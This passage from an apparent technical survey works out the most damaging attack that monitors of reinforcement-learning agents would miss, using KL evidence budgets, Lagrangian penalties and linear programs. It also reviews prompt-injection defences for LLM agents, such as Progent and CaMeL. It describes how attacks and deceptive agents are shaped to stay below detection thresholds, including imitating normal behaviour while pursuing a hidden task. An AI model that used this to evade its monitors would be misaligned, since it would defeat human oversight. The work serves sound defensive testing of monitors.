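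A real attacker has no reason to leave the victim an escape. When Cui and colleagues dropped the requirement to leave one but still allowed only the 20 most likely moves, the collision rate rose to 82.7% and the solution rate fell to 52.7%. The acceleration difference barely changed, at 0.501, and the speed difference rose only to 0.187. This version is more relevant for estimating the harm that a monitor would miss.

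Other researchers add traffic law to the limits. *KG-ASG* (2026) describes test vehicles whose behaviour must make sense in the scene, be physically possible and obey the rules. But some real drivers break the rules, so an attacker that obeys them may be too easy a test. In several of SaFeR's scenes, the attacking vehicle doesn't give way at a junction, which is illegal but realistic.

### Calls that the task requires

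Agents built on language models act by calling software tools, such as a function that sends an email or makes a payment. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. The agent's past calls are a poor guide to whether a new call is legitimate, because that depends on what the user asked for. A payment that would be normal if the user had requested it is suspicious when the user asked for a summary of the news.

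Several defences use the user's request to determine which tool calls an agent may make. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a list of rules before the agent reads anything from outside. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, such as a particular recipient, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

The agent may discover only later that it needs another tool, so the language model can propose new rules along the way. By then, planted text may have misled it. A separate program checks by formal logic whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, the system accepts the new policy P′ automatically only when

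A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, 6% of the updates needed approval.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents remained about as useful as before. The initial rules alone cut it to 2.5%. In the main test, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the formal check blocked nothing. The low rate therefore reflects how well the rules fitted the tasks.

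CaMeL, a stricter design, uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a complete program of tool calls, while the second reads untrusted text but cannot call tools (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Untrusted text may determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch.

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. If one agent includes text from a database in its request to another, the second agent treats that text as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues solve this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests on teams of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL independently, and 0.0% with separate channels. The extra protection made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest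 models.

Other defences reduce task completion more. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an agent that completed 83.7% of its AgentDojo tasks with only a built-in defence and no attack. A policy that tracks where each piece of data came from lowered this to 62.5%. A policy that restricts how information may flow lowered it to 33.2%, about 60% fewer tasks than with the built-in defence alone. For tool-using agents, this loss is the counterpart of a high false alarm rate.

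Checking calls against a plan has fewer drawbacks if a departure from the plan is treated as a reason to look more closely. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that uses ordinary code to compare each tool call with a plan made from the trusted request. A language model then judges only the calls that do not fit the plan.

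Enforcing a list of permitted actions is easier than deciding what belongs on it. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the operating system gives an agent only the functions that its task needs. Agents fooled by planted text tried 2,095 calls to other functions, and the system refused every one. But the list of necessary functions came from the reference solutions in the AgentDojo benchmark, and no defender has such solutions for a new request.

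### Harm through permitted calls

Even a perfect list lets an attacker make the calls that the task requires. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested this by inserting the attacker's call directly, as if the agent were fully under the attacker's control. Despite the defence, attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 combinations of task and attack. In 14 of those 18, the attacker's call was the same type of action as the user's task, so a check on types could not tell the two apart.

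Checking the arguments of each tool call as well narrows the set of plausible actions further, but some harmful actions still pass. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on each call. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 44–47% of the time without the checks. With them, no call that the benchmark counts as harmful ran. However, the benchmark's score missed two kinds of harm. Some payments went to the wrong recipient because the attacker had redirected them to a recipient already on record for the account, and in nine office tasks the agent deleted things on the attacker's orders.

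Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs. For example, an attacker can persuade an agent that must choose a product to pick the attacker's. The agent may legitimately choose any of the products, so only its reason for choosing is wrong.

### When the criteria disagree

An action can be common in normal behaviour without serving a goal. In the five-action example, the third action makes up 10% of normal behaviour, so a ratio cut-off of 0.1 accepts it, but the cautious value rule with a 10% margin rejects it. The log may also happen to contain no examples of a sensible action, such as an emergency stop.

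Value estimates are also unreliable for actions that have never been tried, so an attacker could look for an action that the defender wrongly believes to be good. In the sepsis study, Tang and colleagues considered only treatments that doctors had used at least five times in a given state, so an action had to be both valuable and familiar. SaFeR's vehicles likewise have to pass tests of both likelihood and consequences.

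Whether a researcher should combine criteria in this way depends on how the defender responds to a failed test. If any failure raises an alarm, the attacker must satisfy all the criteria at once. If the operator excuses odd actions that have a good reason and pointless actions that are routine, the attacker needs to satisfy only one criterion. In the five-action example, an attacker who must pass both the ratio cut-off and the value rule can do at most 1 unit of damage per step, but the normal policy fails at least one of the tests in 15% of steps. If passing either test is enough, the normal policy fails in only 5% of steps, but the attacker can do 3 units of damage per step.

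## Computing the most damaging attack within the limits

Testing a monitor against known attacks shows only whether it catches those attacks. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, complained that security researchers often tested monitors this way, although attackers change their methods once a monitor is widely used. A tester can instead write down the monitor's limits and search for the most damaging attack within them.

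A complete search finds the most harm that any attack within the limits can do. An incomplete search may miss the worst attack, so it gives only a lower bound on the harm the monitor could let through. Defenders mostly want the maximum, but several of the practical methods give the lower bound.

Testers usually give the simulated attacker complete knowledge of the victim and the monitor. Kazari and colleagues reason that a monitor that performs well against such an attacker should also perform well against one who knows less. A real attacker has to learn the system first, and the learning may leave traces. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives its attacker a learning procedure and proves that the procedure minimizes the deviation that the victim's detector relies on.

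Zhu and colleagues pick the compromised team members at random, so that a convenient choice of victim doesn't exaggerate the attack's effect. Their worst case therefore applies only to randomly chosen victims, and an attacker who could choose the most important members might do more harm.

### The attacker's decision problem

If the victim's policy is fixed, an attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker then faces a Markov decision process of its own. For an attacker who replaces actions, Russo and Proutiere define this attack MDP as follows:

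- The attacker's state is the pair (s, a), where s is the state of the system and a is the action the victim has just ordered.
- The attacker's action is the substitute ā.
- The system moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, ā), and the victim then orders a′ with probability π(a′ | s′).
- The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, or any other measure of what the attacker wants.

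Without a limit on detection, finding the most damaging attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker needs no memory beyond the current state and order, and standard algorithms can solve the problem.

McMahan and colleagues extend the idea to attackers who can interfere with any of the four exchanges between the victim and its environment, making one decision at each. The discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), so that four exchanges discount as much as one full time step. The enlarged problem's size is polynomial in the original's, so the attacker can compute an optimal attack efficiently. If the victim's decisions depend on past events, the attacker's state has to include those events.

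An attacker benefits from planning ahead because the action that does the most damage now may not lead to the most damage overall. Suppose a monitor accepts two pump speeds when the water level is normal. The fast speed wastes 1 unit of electricity and keeps the level normal. The slow speed wastes nothing but lets the tank run low, and the monitor then accepts only an emergency refill, which wastes 5 units. An attacker who always picks the most damaging acceptable action runs the pump fast and wastes 1 unit per step. An attacker who plans ahead alternates between the slow speed and the refill, wasting an average of 2.5 units per step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a normal starting level, the total damage is 10 for the first attacker and 23.7 for the second.

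### Forbidding implausible actions

The simplest way to add a limit is action masking, which removes every action outside the plausible set before the attacker plans. Let B(s, a) be the substitutes that the monitor would accept when the victim orders a in state s. Planning then repeats the update

V(s, a) ← max over ā in B(s, a) of [ D(s, a, ā) + γ E V(s′, a′) ]

where D is the immediate damage and V is the most damage the attacker can still do. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ, so the values settle. If the tester doesn't know the transition probabilities, an agent can learn the values by trial and error with the same restricted maximum.

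Masking prevents the attacker from ever breaking the limit, even while it is still learning. If the model is known, masking also gives the tester a true upper bound on the damage an attack can do within the chosen sets.

But the ceiling applies only to a monitor that inspects actions one at a time. Russo and Proutiere note that the best attack under a mask is deterministic. The update always selects the most damaging item on a list, so the attack makes the same substitution whenever the same situation arises. When the attacker forces the third action at every step, as in the earlier example, a CUSUM monitor soon detects the repetition. To keep such an attack hidden, the tester has to limit how often the attacker uses an action as well as which actions it uses.

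### Putting a price on abnormality

Kazari and colleagues constrain the attacker's average normality score instead. Their attacker sees each teammate's predictions about the victim and knows the teammate's alarm threshold βᵢ. It tries to minimise the team's return while keeping the expected score E[cᵢ] at or above βᵢ for every teammate i at every time step.

Solving this exactly is impractical. Each score depends on the last w steps, and every teammate adds a new constraint at every step. Kazari and colleagues replace all of one teammate's constraints with a single constraint on the discounted sum:

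E[ Σ γ^(t−1) zᵢ(t) ] ≥ βᵢ / (1 − γ)

Here zᵢ(t) is the score z of the single action at step t. They prove that any attack that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies this one:

1. Divide the first T steps into windows. The expected average in each window is at least βᵢ, so the expected average over all T steps is too.
2. The discounted sum, multiplied by 1 − γ, is a weighted average of these running averages for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The weights are (1 − γ)² γ^(T−1) T, which add up to 1.
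3. A weighted average of numbers that are all at least βᵢ is itself at least βᵢ.

The easier problem therefore allows every attack that the original allows, so its solution is an upper bound on the damage from any attack that is undetectable in expectation.

The easier problem also allows some attacks that the monitor would catch. In the five-action example, suppose the limit is −0.55 and γ is 0.99. An attacker could take the first action for 201 steps and the fifth from then on. This satisfies the discounted constraint because the steps after 201 get only 13% of the total weight. But if the monitor averages the score over the whole episode, that average would fall below the limit about 30 steps after the switch.

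To solve the easier problem, Kazari and colleagues give each constraint a weight λᵢ, which acts as a price for looking abnormal to teammate i. If V is the attacker's expected return and Cᵢ is the discounted sum of scores, the combined objective, or Lagrangian, is

L = V + Σ λᵢ ( Cᵢ − βᵢ / (1 − γ) )

For fixed weights, maximising L is again ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker's reward at each step is −R + Σ λᵢzᵢ, where R is the team's reward. The full method alternates between two updates:

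1. Train the attacker on this reward.
2. Adjust each weight, with a small step size η:

λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ − η( Cᵢ − βᵢ / (1 − γ) ) )

If the attacker looks too abnormal to teammate i, Cᵢ is below the limit, so λᵢ rises and the next version of the attacker behaves more cautiously. If the attacker stays well within the limit, λᵢ falls.

Kazari and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that replacing the constraints with weighted penalties does not change the best achievable return. The lowest value of max L over all choices of weights equals the best return under the constraints. The theorem requires bounded scores, so every action needs at least a small predicted probability. It also requires some policy that satisfies the constraints by a margin. The victim's normal policy usually does, since a sensible threshold lies below the normal average.

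Kazari and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of several fixed sets of weights instead of adjusting the weights to reach a particular threshold. A weight of zero gives the unrestricted attack on actions. In the larger StarCraft battle, the monitor still caught an attacker with an average weight of 0.015 in under ten steps on average.

Kazari and colleagues conclude that if a defender solves the easier problem, no attack that is undetectable in expectation can do more damage than that solution. This guarantee holds only for the optimal solution, and they trained each attacker for 20,000 episodes with a neural network, which may not have found the best policy. The damage they measured is therefore a lower bound on the easier problem's maximum, and an attack that is undetectable in expectation might exceed it.

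### The best attack on the average score

The five-action example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the attacker keeps the average normality score at its normal value of −0.55. A real threshold would be lower to avoid constant false alarms, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.

The first action has a score of 0 and does no damage. Every other action uses up some of the permitted 0.55, so the attacker should choose the one that does the most damage per unit of score.

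| Action | Damage | Score cost | Damage per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| Third | 3 | 1.79 | 1.67 |
| Fourth | 6 | 2.71 | 2.22 |
| Fifth | 10 | 4.09 | 2.44 |

The fifth action does the most damage relative to how much of the limit it uses. The attacker can take it in 0.547/4.094, or about 13%, of steps without exceeding the limit, and takes the first action in the other 87%. This mix does 1.34 units of damage per step, compared with 0.89 for normal behaviour.

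This solution corresponds to λ = 2.44. λ also measures how sensitive the damage is to the threshold, so lowering the threshold by 0.1 lets the attacker do another 0.24 units of damage per step.

The alternating method never produces the 87–13 mixture in a single round. At any penalty below 2.44, the best policy is to take the fifth action every time, and at any higher penalty it is to take the first every time. The penalty rises by about 3.55η after a round of fifth actions and falls by 0.55η after a round of first actions. These changes balance when about 13% of rounds use the fifth action, so the average over many rounds approaches the right mixture. But a tester who kept only the last attacker would report damage of either 10 or 0.

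This is the mixture described earlier. It passes the score monitor on average, but a monitor that uses the full probabilities gets about 0.66 nats of evidence per step, enough to move from even odds to 100 to 1 in about seven steps.

The earlier mild attack, which only slightly raises the probability of the fifth action, does 0.50 extra units of damage per step instead of 0.45 and gives only 0.06 nats of evidence. However, the score monitor can detect it over a long enough window. The 0.45-unit attack evades the score monitor, but the other monitor would catch it. An attacker that must keep the average score at −0.55 and also give at most 0.06 nats per step can do at most about 0.15 units of extra damage. A tester who knows that the defender runs both monitors should therefore include both limits in the same calculation. Calculating the damage under each limit separately and taking the larger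 result would overstate it by a factor of more than three.

### The linear program

Russo and Proutiere limit the evidence an attack leaves, which in their setting comes only from how the state changes. They turn the search for the most damaging attack into a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers can solve such problems reliably even with many thousands of unknowns.

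The trick is to solve for how often things happen rather than for the attacker's policy. Let ξ(s, a, ā) be the share of time, with later steps counting for less, in which the system is in state s, the victim orders a and the attacker substitutes ā. The program chooses these shares to minimise

Σ ξ(s, a, ā) r(s, a)

subject to four conditions:

1. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
2. They are consistent with the system and the victim's policy. The time spent in each state must match the rate at which the system starts there or arrives from other states.
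3. The average evidence, Σ ξ(s, a, ā) KL( P(·|s, ā) ‖ P(·|s, a) ), is at most ε.
4. The share is zero for any substitution that could lead to a state the ordered action could never produce.

Dividing ξ(s, a, ā) by the total for the same s and a gives the probability with which the attacker should make that substitution.

The best attack is generally randomised. A deterministic attack either always makes a given substitution or never does, so it can produce only certain levels of evidence. If the limit lies between two of these levels, a deterministic attacker has to stay at the lower one, while a randomised attacker can mix the two and reach the limit.

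Russo and Proutiere saw this jump in their stock-keeping simulation, in which a shop holds up to 35 items and sells about six per round. They trained a deterministic attacker with a penalty on evidence. When the penalty weight was below about 12, the attack gave 0.56 nats of evidence per step, and above that it gave none. The randomised attack from the linear program could use levels between these two, and it did more damage with less evidence.

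Randomness also makes the same damage harder to detect. Suppose a tank's next water level is on target on average, with bell-curve disturbances, and damage is the squared distance from the target. An attacker could raise the expected damage by a tenth by pushing the level by a fixed amount, which gives 0.05 nats of evidence per step. Adding random noise instead does the same expected damage but gives only 0.0023 nats, because a slightly wider bell curve is hard to tell from the original. For linear control systems, Russo and Proutiere prove that the best attack with added Gaussian noise beats the best deterministic one.

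However, the linear program has a weakness as a safety test. The monitor receives a blend of ordinary and attacked steps, but the third condition measures the evidence from each substitution separately and then averages the results. This average is always at least as large as the evidence from the blend, and often far larger.

The gap can be large, as in the earlier example of the pump that can raise the water by 4 cm at half speed but not at low speed. If the attacker replaces one half-speed order in ten with low speed, the chance of a 4 cm rise drops from 33% to 30%, which gives 0.0025 nats per step. The linear program uses a value of 0.041 nats for the same change, sixteen times as much. With a limit of 0.04 nats, the attacker can therefore replace only about 10% of the orders in the program, while the true limit would allow 38%. The program's answer is a lower bound on the possible damage,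 and here it is almost four times too low.

Russo and Proutiere use a second approximation, which can err in the other direction. They discount later evidence to keep the problem linear, and in all their tests the discounted rate was no higher than the long-run rate. The difference disappears as the discount factor approaches 1.

The program can also run in reverse, fixing the damage and minimising the evidence. Russo and Proutiere suggest that a defender use this to compare policies. If two policies perform equally well, the one that forces an attacker to leave more evidence may be the better choice. The reverse program also overstates the evidence, so it may make a policy look safer than it is.

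### Making an outcome look like chance

An attacker may want to cause one particular event, such as a server breakdown, rather than a large total loss. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) studies a hostile player who must cause such an event with certainty while behaving as much as possible like an average player. Average players sometimes cause the event by accident, as when many honest customers overload a server. The hostile player tries to make the event look like one of these accidents.

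Karabag and colleagues measure the evidence over the whole game, not step by step. They call an action permissible in a state if an average player sometimes takes it there. Permissible actions can still lead into a trap, a state from which the opponent can prevent an average player from ever causing the event the hostile player wants. A hostile player in a trap must either fail or take an impermissible action, so the planner has to avoid traps from the start.

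An attacker who changes how often an accident happens gives the defender a minimum amount of evidence, because a record of the whole game contains at least as much information as whether the accident happened. If the accident normally happens in a fraction q of games and the attacker causes it every time, each game gives at least ln(1/q) nats. For q = 5%, that is 3.0 nats, so two games are enough to exceed odds of 100 to 1. An attacker who only doubled the frequency to 10% could give as little as 0.02 nats per game, and the defender might need more than 200 games.

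*Deception in Supervisory Control* (2019) describes the same strategy for an agent that secretly pursues its own task. The agent should imitate the ways of completing the task that are most likely under the policy it is supposed to follow.

In Karabag and colleagues' game, the opponent can respond by choosing a policy that makes hostile and average players behave as differently as possible. They prove that the game has an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, and that repeated value updates can find it. A hostile player can do better if the opponent plays badly, but must first learn how the opponent plays. Experimenting would expose the hostile player, so their learning algorithm uses only records of games between the opponent and average players.

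### Disguising a known attack

An older approach starts with a working attack and changes it until it resembles ordinary activity. Wagner and Soto studied this in intrusion detection, where a monitor watches the requests a program makes to the operating system. In a mimicry attack, as they describe it, the intruder hides harmful activity in a record that the monitor accepts as the program's own behaviour. They defend studying such attacks by comparing it with cryptography, where designers learn to make good codes partly by breaking other people's.

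Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, automated a manipulator's disguise in a simulated financial market. The manipulator uses spoofing, which means misleading other traders about demand by placing orders it does not intend to fulfil. It disguises itself by behaving like a market maker, a legitimate trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell.

A neural network, the generator, rewrites the manipulator's sequence of orders. Its training penalises it for orders that a detector recognises as manipulation and for large changes from the original sequence. The second penalty is meant to preserve the effect on prices. Once the generator can fool the detector, Wang and Wellman retrain the detector on the original and all the disguised versions, then train a new generator against it. They repeat this three times and test each version on 2,048 sequences.

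| Strategy | Effect on price | Payoff | Caught by previous detector | Caught by retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original manipulation | 1.00 | 411 | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 0.50 | 362 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 0.30 | 310 | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 0.22 | 303 | 0% | 100% |
| Market maker | 0.15 | 121 | – | – |
| Same trades, no false orders | 0.00 | 324 | – | – |

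Each disguise fooled the existing detector almost completely, and each retrained detector then caught it every time. The manipulation's effect on prices dropped by half with the first disguise and by nearly four-fifths with the third. By the second disguise, manipulation no longer increased profit. The manipulator earned 310, while a trader who made the same genuine trades without false orders earned 324, a difference that is not statistically significant.

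Even the remaining effect of 0.22 may be mostly noise. Wang and Wellman count any effect in the wrong direction as zero, so a strategy with no systematic effect would still have a positive average. The market maker, whose orders are not meant to mislead anyone, scored 0.15. Wang and Wellman also kept only simulations in which the original manipulation had noticeably moved the price in the intended direction, which favours the original in the comparison.

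Wang and Wellman acknowledge that their results don't show that every hidden manipulation is weak. Their generator is trained to stay close to the original orders, not to maximise the effect on prices, and a change that destroys the effect incurs the same penalty as a harmless one of the same size. An attacker who planned directly for damage within the detector's limits might keep more of the effect, so these figures are another lower bound on the possible damage.

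In *Counter-Empirical Attacking based on Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Time-Relevant Scoring System*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) test systems that score users' behaviour, including one for a cloud computing platform shared by several teams. The score is meant to encourage teams to use their existing computing capacity before they ask for more, so good behaviour should raise it. The attacker looks for sequences of activity that move the score in the wrong direction. It is also penalised for sequences that differ too much from real users' records.

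The table shows how often each type of action occurred in real data and in three versions of the simulation.

| Action | Real data | Attack only | Attack with imitation | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for capacity | 1.48% | 32.73% | 9.73% | 12.73% |
| Use capacity | 83.61% | 61.64% | 88.64% | 76.64% |
| Wait | 14.91% | 5.63% | 1.63% | 10.63% |

Without imitation, the attacker asked for capacity 22 times as often as real users. Imitation reduced this to between six and seven times as often. A monitor that counted the three types of action and treated each action as independent would gain 0.77 nats of evidence per action from the pure attack and 0.20 from the disguised one. It would reach odds of 100 to 1 after about six actions of the pure attack or 23 of the disguised one.

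Much of the evidence against the disguised attack seems to come from poor imitation of normal behaviour. A version that only imitated, with no harmful aim, still produced 0.17 nats of evidence per action. In a second test, on a simulated credit system, imitation barely changed how often the attack used the rarest action, repaying a debt without making any purchases. This action made up 0.14% of real activity, 13.02% of activity under the pure attack and 12.23% under the attack with imitation. A more accurate behaviour model might therefore allow an equally harmful attack that is much harder to detect.

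Sun and colleagues wanted a realistic attacker to help improve the scoring system, not to evade a monitor. They trained the system against the attacks, and a system trained against behaviour that no user would show may learn the wrong lessons. To check this, they measured how well different versions of the system separated 50 hand-labelled records of very good behaviour from 50 of very bad behaviour. The version trained against an attacker without imitation did worst.

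## How damage grows with departure from normal behaviour

An optimised attack shows how much harm is possible under one limit. A defender choosing the limit also needs to know how quickly the harm rises as the limit loosens. In the five-action example, a short formula gives this rate.

### The most damaging mix of actions

Suppose the attacker can give the five actions any probabilities q, as long as the evidence per step, KL(q‖p), stays within a limit. Here p is the normal policy. The most damaging choice multiplies each normal probability by an exponential of the action's damage, d(a):

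w(a) = p(a) exp( η d(a) ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η sets how aggressive the attack is. At η = 0 the victim behaves normally, and as η grows, the fifth action comes to dominate.

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves this for a different purpose. Lam wanted to know how far a simulation's predictions could be off if its assumed probabilities were slightly wrong, which is mathematically the same question. The result also follows from an identity that holds for every q:

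KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖w) + η D(q) − ln Z

where D(q) is the average damage under q. If another attack gives the same evidence as w, the left side is the same for both. But KL(q‖w) is zero for w and positive for any other attack, so the other attack must do less damage.

For a given limit, a tester only has to search over one number, η. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) uses bisection or a similar method for this search when finding the worst case near a statistical model. Actions that have zero probability under normal behaviour stay at zero, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that this must be true under any limit on KL divergence.

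The table shows how damage and evidence change with η. The last two columns give the number of steps it takes to move a monitor from even odds to odds of 100 to 1, and the damage the attacker has done by then beyond the normal 0.89 per step.

| η | Damage per step | Evidence per step (nats) | Steps to 100 to 1 | Extra damage by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.004 | 1,118 | 177 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.020 | 236 | 85 |
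| 0.2 | 1.84 | 0.11 | 41 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 5.71 | 1.54 | 3 | 14 |
| Always the fifth action | 10 | 4.6 | 1 | 9 |

At η = 0.2, the attacker raises the fifth action's probability from 1% to 6%, the fourth's from 4% to 10% and the third's from 10% to 14%. This roughly doubles the damage per step. By the time the odds reach 100 to 1, the attacker has done about 40 units of extra damage. An attacker who always forces the fifth action reaches the same odds in one step, after about 9 units of extra damage. These figures assume a monitor that tests for the exact attack being used, and real monitors will usually be slower.

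Earlier attacks on the same agent do less damage than is possible with the evidence they give away. Moving five percentage points from the first action to the fifth does 0.50 extra units of damage and gives away 0.06 nats of evidence, while the best attack with that much evidence does 0.67 extra units. The attack that fools the average normality score does 0.45 extra units and gives away 0.66 nats, but an attacker could do about 2.8 extra units with that much evidence.

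### The square-root law

For small η, doubling η doubles the extra damage but quadruples the evidence. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) derives the first part. The rate at which average damage rises with η equals the variance of the damage, V, so the extra damage is about Vη. The evidence is about Vη²/2. Combining the two gives

extra damage per step ≈ √( 2V × KL )

In the five-action example, V is 2.80, so the extra damage is about 2.37 times the square root of the KL divergence. For η = 0.1 this gives 0.33, below the true value of 0.36. Lam also derives the next term, which depends on how skewed the distribution of damage is. It adds about 1.6 times the KL divergence, which brings the estimate to 0.36.

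The formula depends on the variance, V, because an attacker needs normal behaviour to include both harmful and harmless actions. If every action did 3 units of damage, V would be zero and changing the actions' probabilities would do no extra harm.

*Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) finds the same square-root growth for a family of divergences. It also notes that the worst-case cost rises linearly with the penalty weight when a penalty, instead of a limit, restricts the attacker. The two findings agree because the penalty weight corresponds to η, and the divergence grows as the square of η.

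The extra damage per step grows with the square root of the evidence per step, so an attacker who cuts the evidence to a quarter only halves the damage. Detection then takes four times as long, so the total extra damage doubles. With no time limit, there is no best speed, because a slower attack always does more harm in the end.

A task of fixed length has a best speed. In a 25-step game, an attacker who wants the odds to reach 100 to 1 only at the last step can depart from normal behaviour by 0.18 nats per step. At that rate, η ≈ 0.24 and the attacker does about 32 extra units of damage in total.

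More generally, if the attacker may give away K nats in total over n steps, the best plan spends K/n per step. The total extra damage is then about

n × √( 2V × K/n ) = √( 2V × K × n )

so it grows as the square root of time. Suppose K is 0.5 nats, which means no monitor can bring the sum of its two error probabilities below 50%. Over 100 steps, the attacker can do about 17 extra units of damage, or 19% of the 89 units that occur normally. Over 10,000 steps, the attacker can do about 170, but that is only 2% of the normal damage. The harm from a well-hidden attack has no ceiling, yet as a share of ordinary losses it shrinks towards nothing.

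### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the victim is always in the same state, that the defender knows the normal policy exactly, and that harm simply adds up. Dropping any of these assumptions can change the result considerably.

With several states, the attacker does the most harm by using the same η in all of them, which concentrates the evidence where mistakes do more damage. Suppose the victim spends 90% of its time in the five-action state and 10% in a similar state where every action does ten times as much damage. For small departures, using the same η does about 1.7 times as much harm as producing equal evidence in both states.

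Actions can also do harm later. Lam extends the square-root law to costs that depend on a whole sequence of independent random events, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue. The law then uses the variance of an event's total effect, found by adding up its effects on the final cost at every position it could occupy in the sequence. An action that does no immediate harm can therefore be worth forcing if it raises later costs. Lam's extension doesn't cover a victim whose policy responds to the changing state. Against such a victim, the attacker has to plan as described earlier.

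If a defender knows the normal policy only from records of N steps, even an endless attack gives them evidence of at most about N times the divergence per step, because they can never rule out that the records were slightly unrepresentative. With 1,000 recorded steps, an attack at 0.001 nats per step never gives more than about 1 nat. It does 0.076 extra units of damage per step, or 7,600 units in 100,000 steps. Over the same period, an attacker limited to 1 nat in total could do only about 750 units against a defender who knew the policy exactly. Imperfect records can therefore let damage grow in proportion to the number of steps, rather than to its square root.

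Learning during operation may close some of this gap. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* proves that its detector, which starts without a model of the environment, has a detection efficiency of the same order as detectors that have one. It also detects intermittent attacks. However, it needs to learn enough from untampered data before the attacker starts interfering with that data.

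An attacker who wants to cause irreversible harm does better by departing sharply from normal behaviour. Suppose a pipe bursts whenever the fifth action occurs twice in a row. An attacker who forces this action at every step bursts the pipe in two steps, just as a monitor that allows one false alarm in 10,000 steps reacts. The attack with η = 0.2 lasts about 83 steps before the same monitor reacts, but it bursts the pipe only about one time in five.

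Repair also makes slow attacks less effective. If a maintenance crew can repair one extra unit of damage per step, the attack with η = 0.2 does no lasting damage, because it adds only 0.95 units per step.

The square-root law can underestimate the damage from rare disasters. A sixth action might occur once in a million steps under the normal policy and do 100,000 units of damage. An attacker who takes it once in a thousand steps produces only 0.006 nats of evidence per step but raises the average damage by 100 units per step, while the square-root formula predicts a rise of about 11. Lam's proof requires extreme damage to be exponentially rare. Without that condition, the worst-case damage can be infinite at any positive level of evidence. A defender therefore needs to examine the worst normal actions separately, even if they are very rare.

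### The trade-off in simulations

Kazari and colleagues measured the trade-off by training attackers with different penalties for looking abnormal. They plotted the team's remaining success against the share of attacked episodes that the monitor caught at a fixed false alarm rate. They measured success by win rate in the two StarCraft battles and by total reward in tag and foraging, scaled so that 1 was the team's success with no attack and 0 its success under the unrestricted attack on actions.

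In both StarCraft battles and in tag, attackers that were harder to detect did less harm. They stayed hidden by keeping close to the victim's original policy, which let the team complete more of its task. The exception was foraging, where one attacker did full damage although the monitor caught it only about 20% of the time.

The square-root law helps distinguish Kazari and colleagues' two explanations for the exception. The first is that the agents' observations are too weakly related, in which case a given departure would produce little evidence for the monitor. The second is that the task requires very precise cooperation, in which case V would be large.

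Better information for the monitor would help if the first explanation is right, but the second might require a more forgiving task or team policy. The same monitor detected the unrestricted attack in foraging fairly reliably, so teammates could predict one another well enough to notice blunt interference. This slightly favours the second explanation. Running the monitor with a full view of the grid would test this more directly.

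*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) later used Kazari's monitor to compare the stealth of several attacks on teams. According to the paper, the rival attack MASafe performs strongly because it interferes with every agent and does not try to stay hidden. Comparing attacks by damage alone would favour such methods.

The type of limit matters as well as its size. In Russo and Proutiere's inventory simulation, an attack with an evidence limit took about three times as long to detect as a similarly harmful attack with a distance limit, which suggests that it produced about a third as much evidence per step.

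Outside reinforcement learning control tasks, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Eavesdropping in BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) simulates an eavesdropper on two parties who agree on a secret key by exchanging particles of light. Eavesdropping causes errors that the parties can check for. On a channel with 1% noise, a trained eavesdropper obtained 10.5 correct bits per episode and went almost unnoticed. One that intercepted at a fixed rate obtained 46.6 bits, but the parties detected it 99.4% of the time. If they discard the key whenever they detect eavesdropping, the fixed-rate eavesdropper gets less than one useful bit per episode on average.

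Noise did not help the trained eavesdroppers. They collected fewer bits at 3% noise, and at 5% the parties detected them about as often as the fixed-rate eavesdropper. Presumably the natural errors left less room for the errors that eavesdropping adds. In the water tank example, by contrast, turbulence helps hide the attack.

### A limit on aggression in linear systems

Some systems allow an attacker only so much aggression before the damage becomes unlimited. Russo and Proutiere study a linear control system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus bell-curve noise. Damage is the squared distance from the target. Their attacker minimises

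evidence − β × damage

averaged over time. The factor β does the same job as η in the five-action example.

A single step shows why β has a limit. Suppose the state normally follows a bell curve around the target with variance σ². Multiplying this curve by exp(βx²) gives another bell curve, with variance

σ² / ( 1 − 2βσ² )

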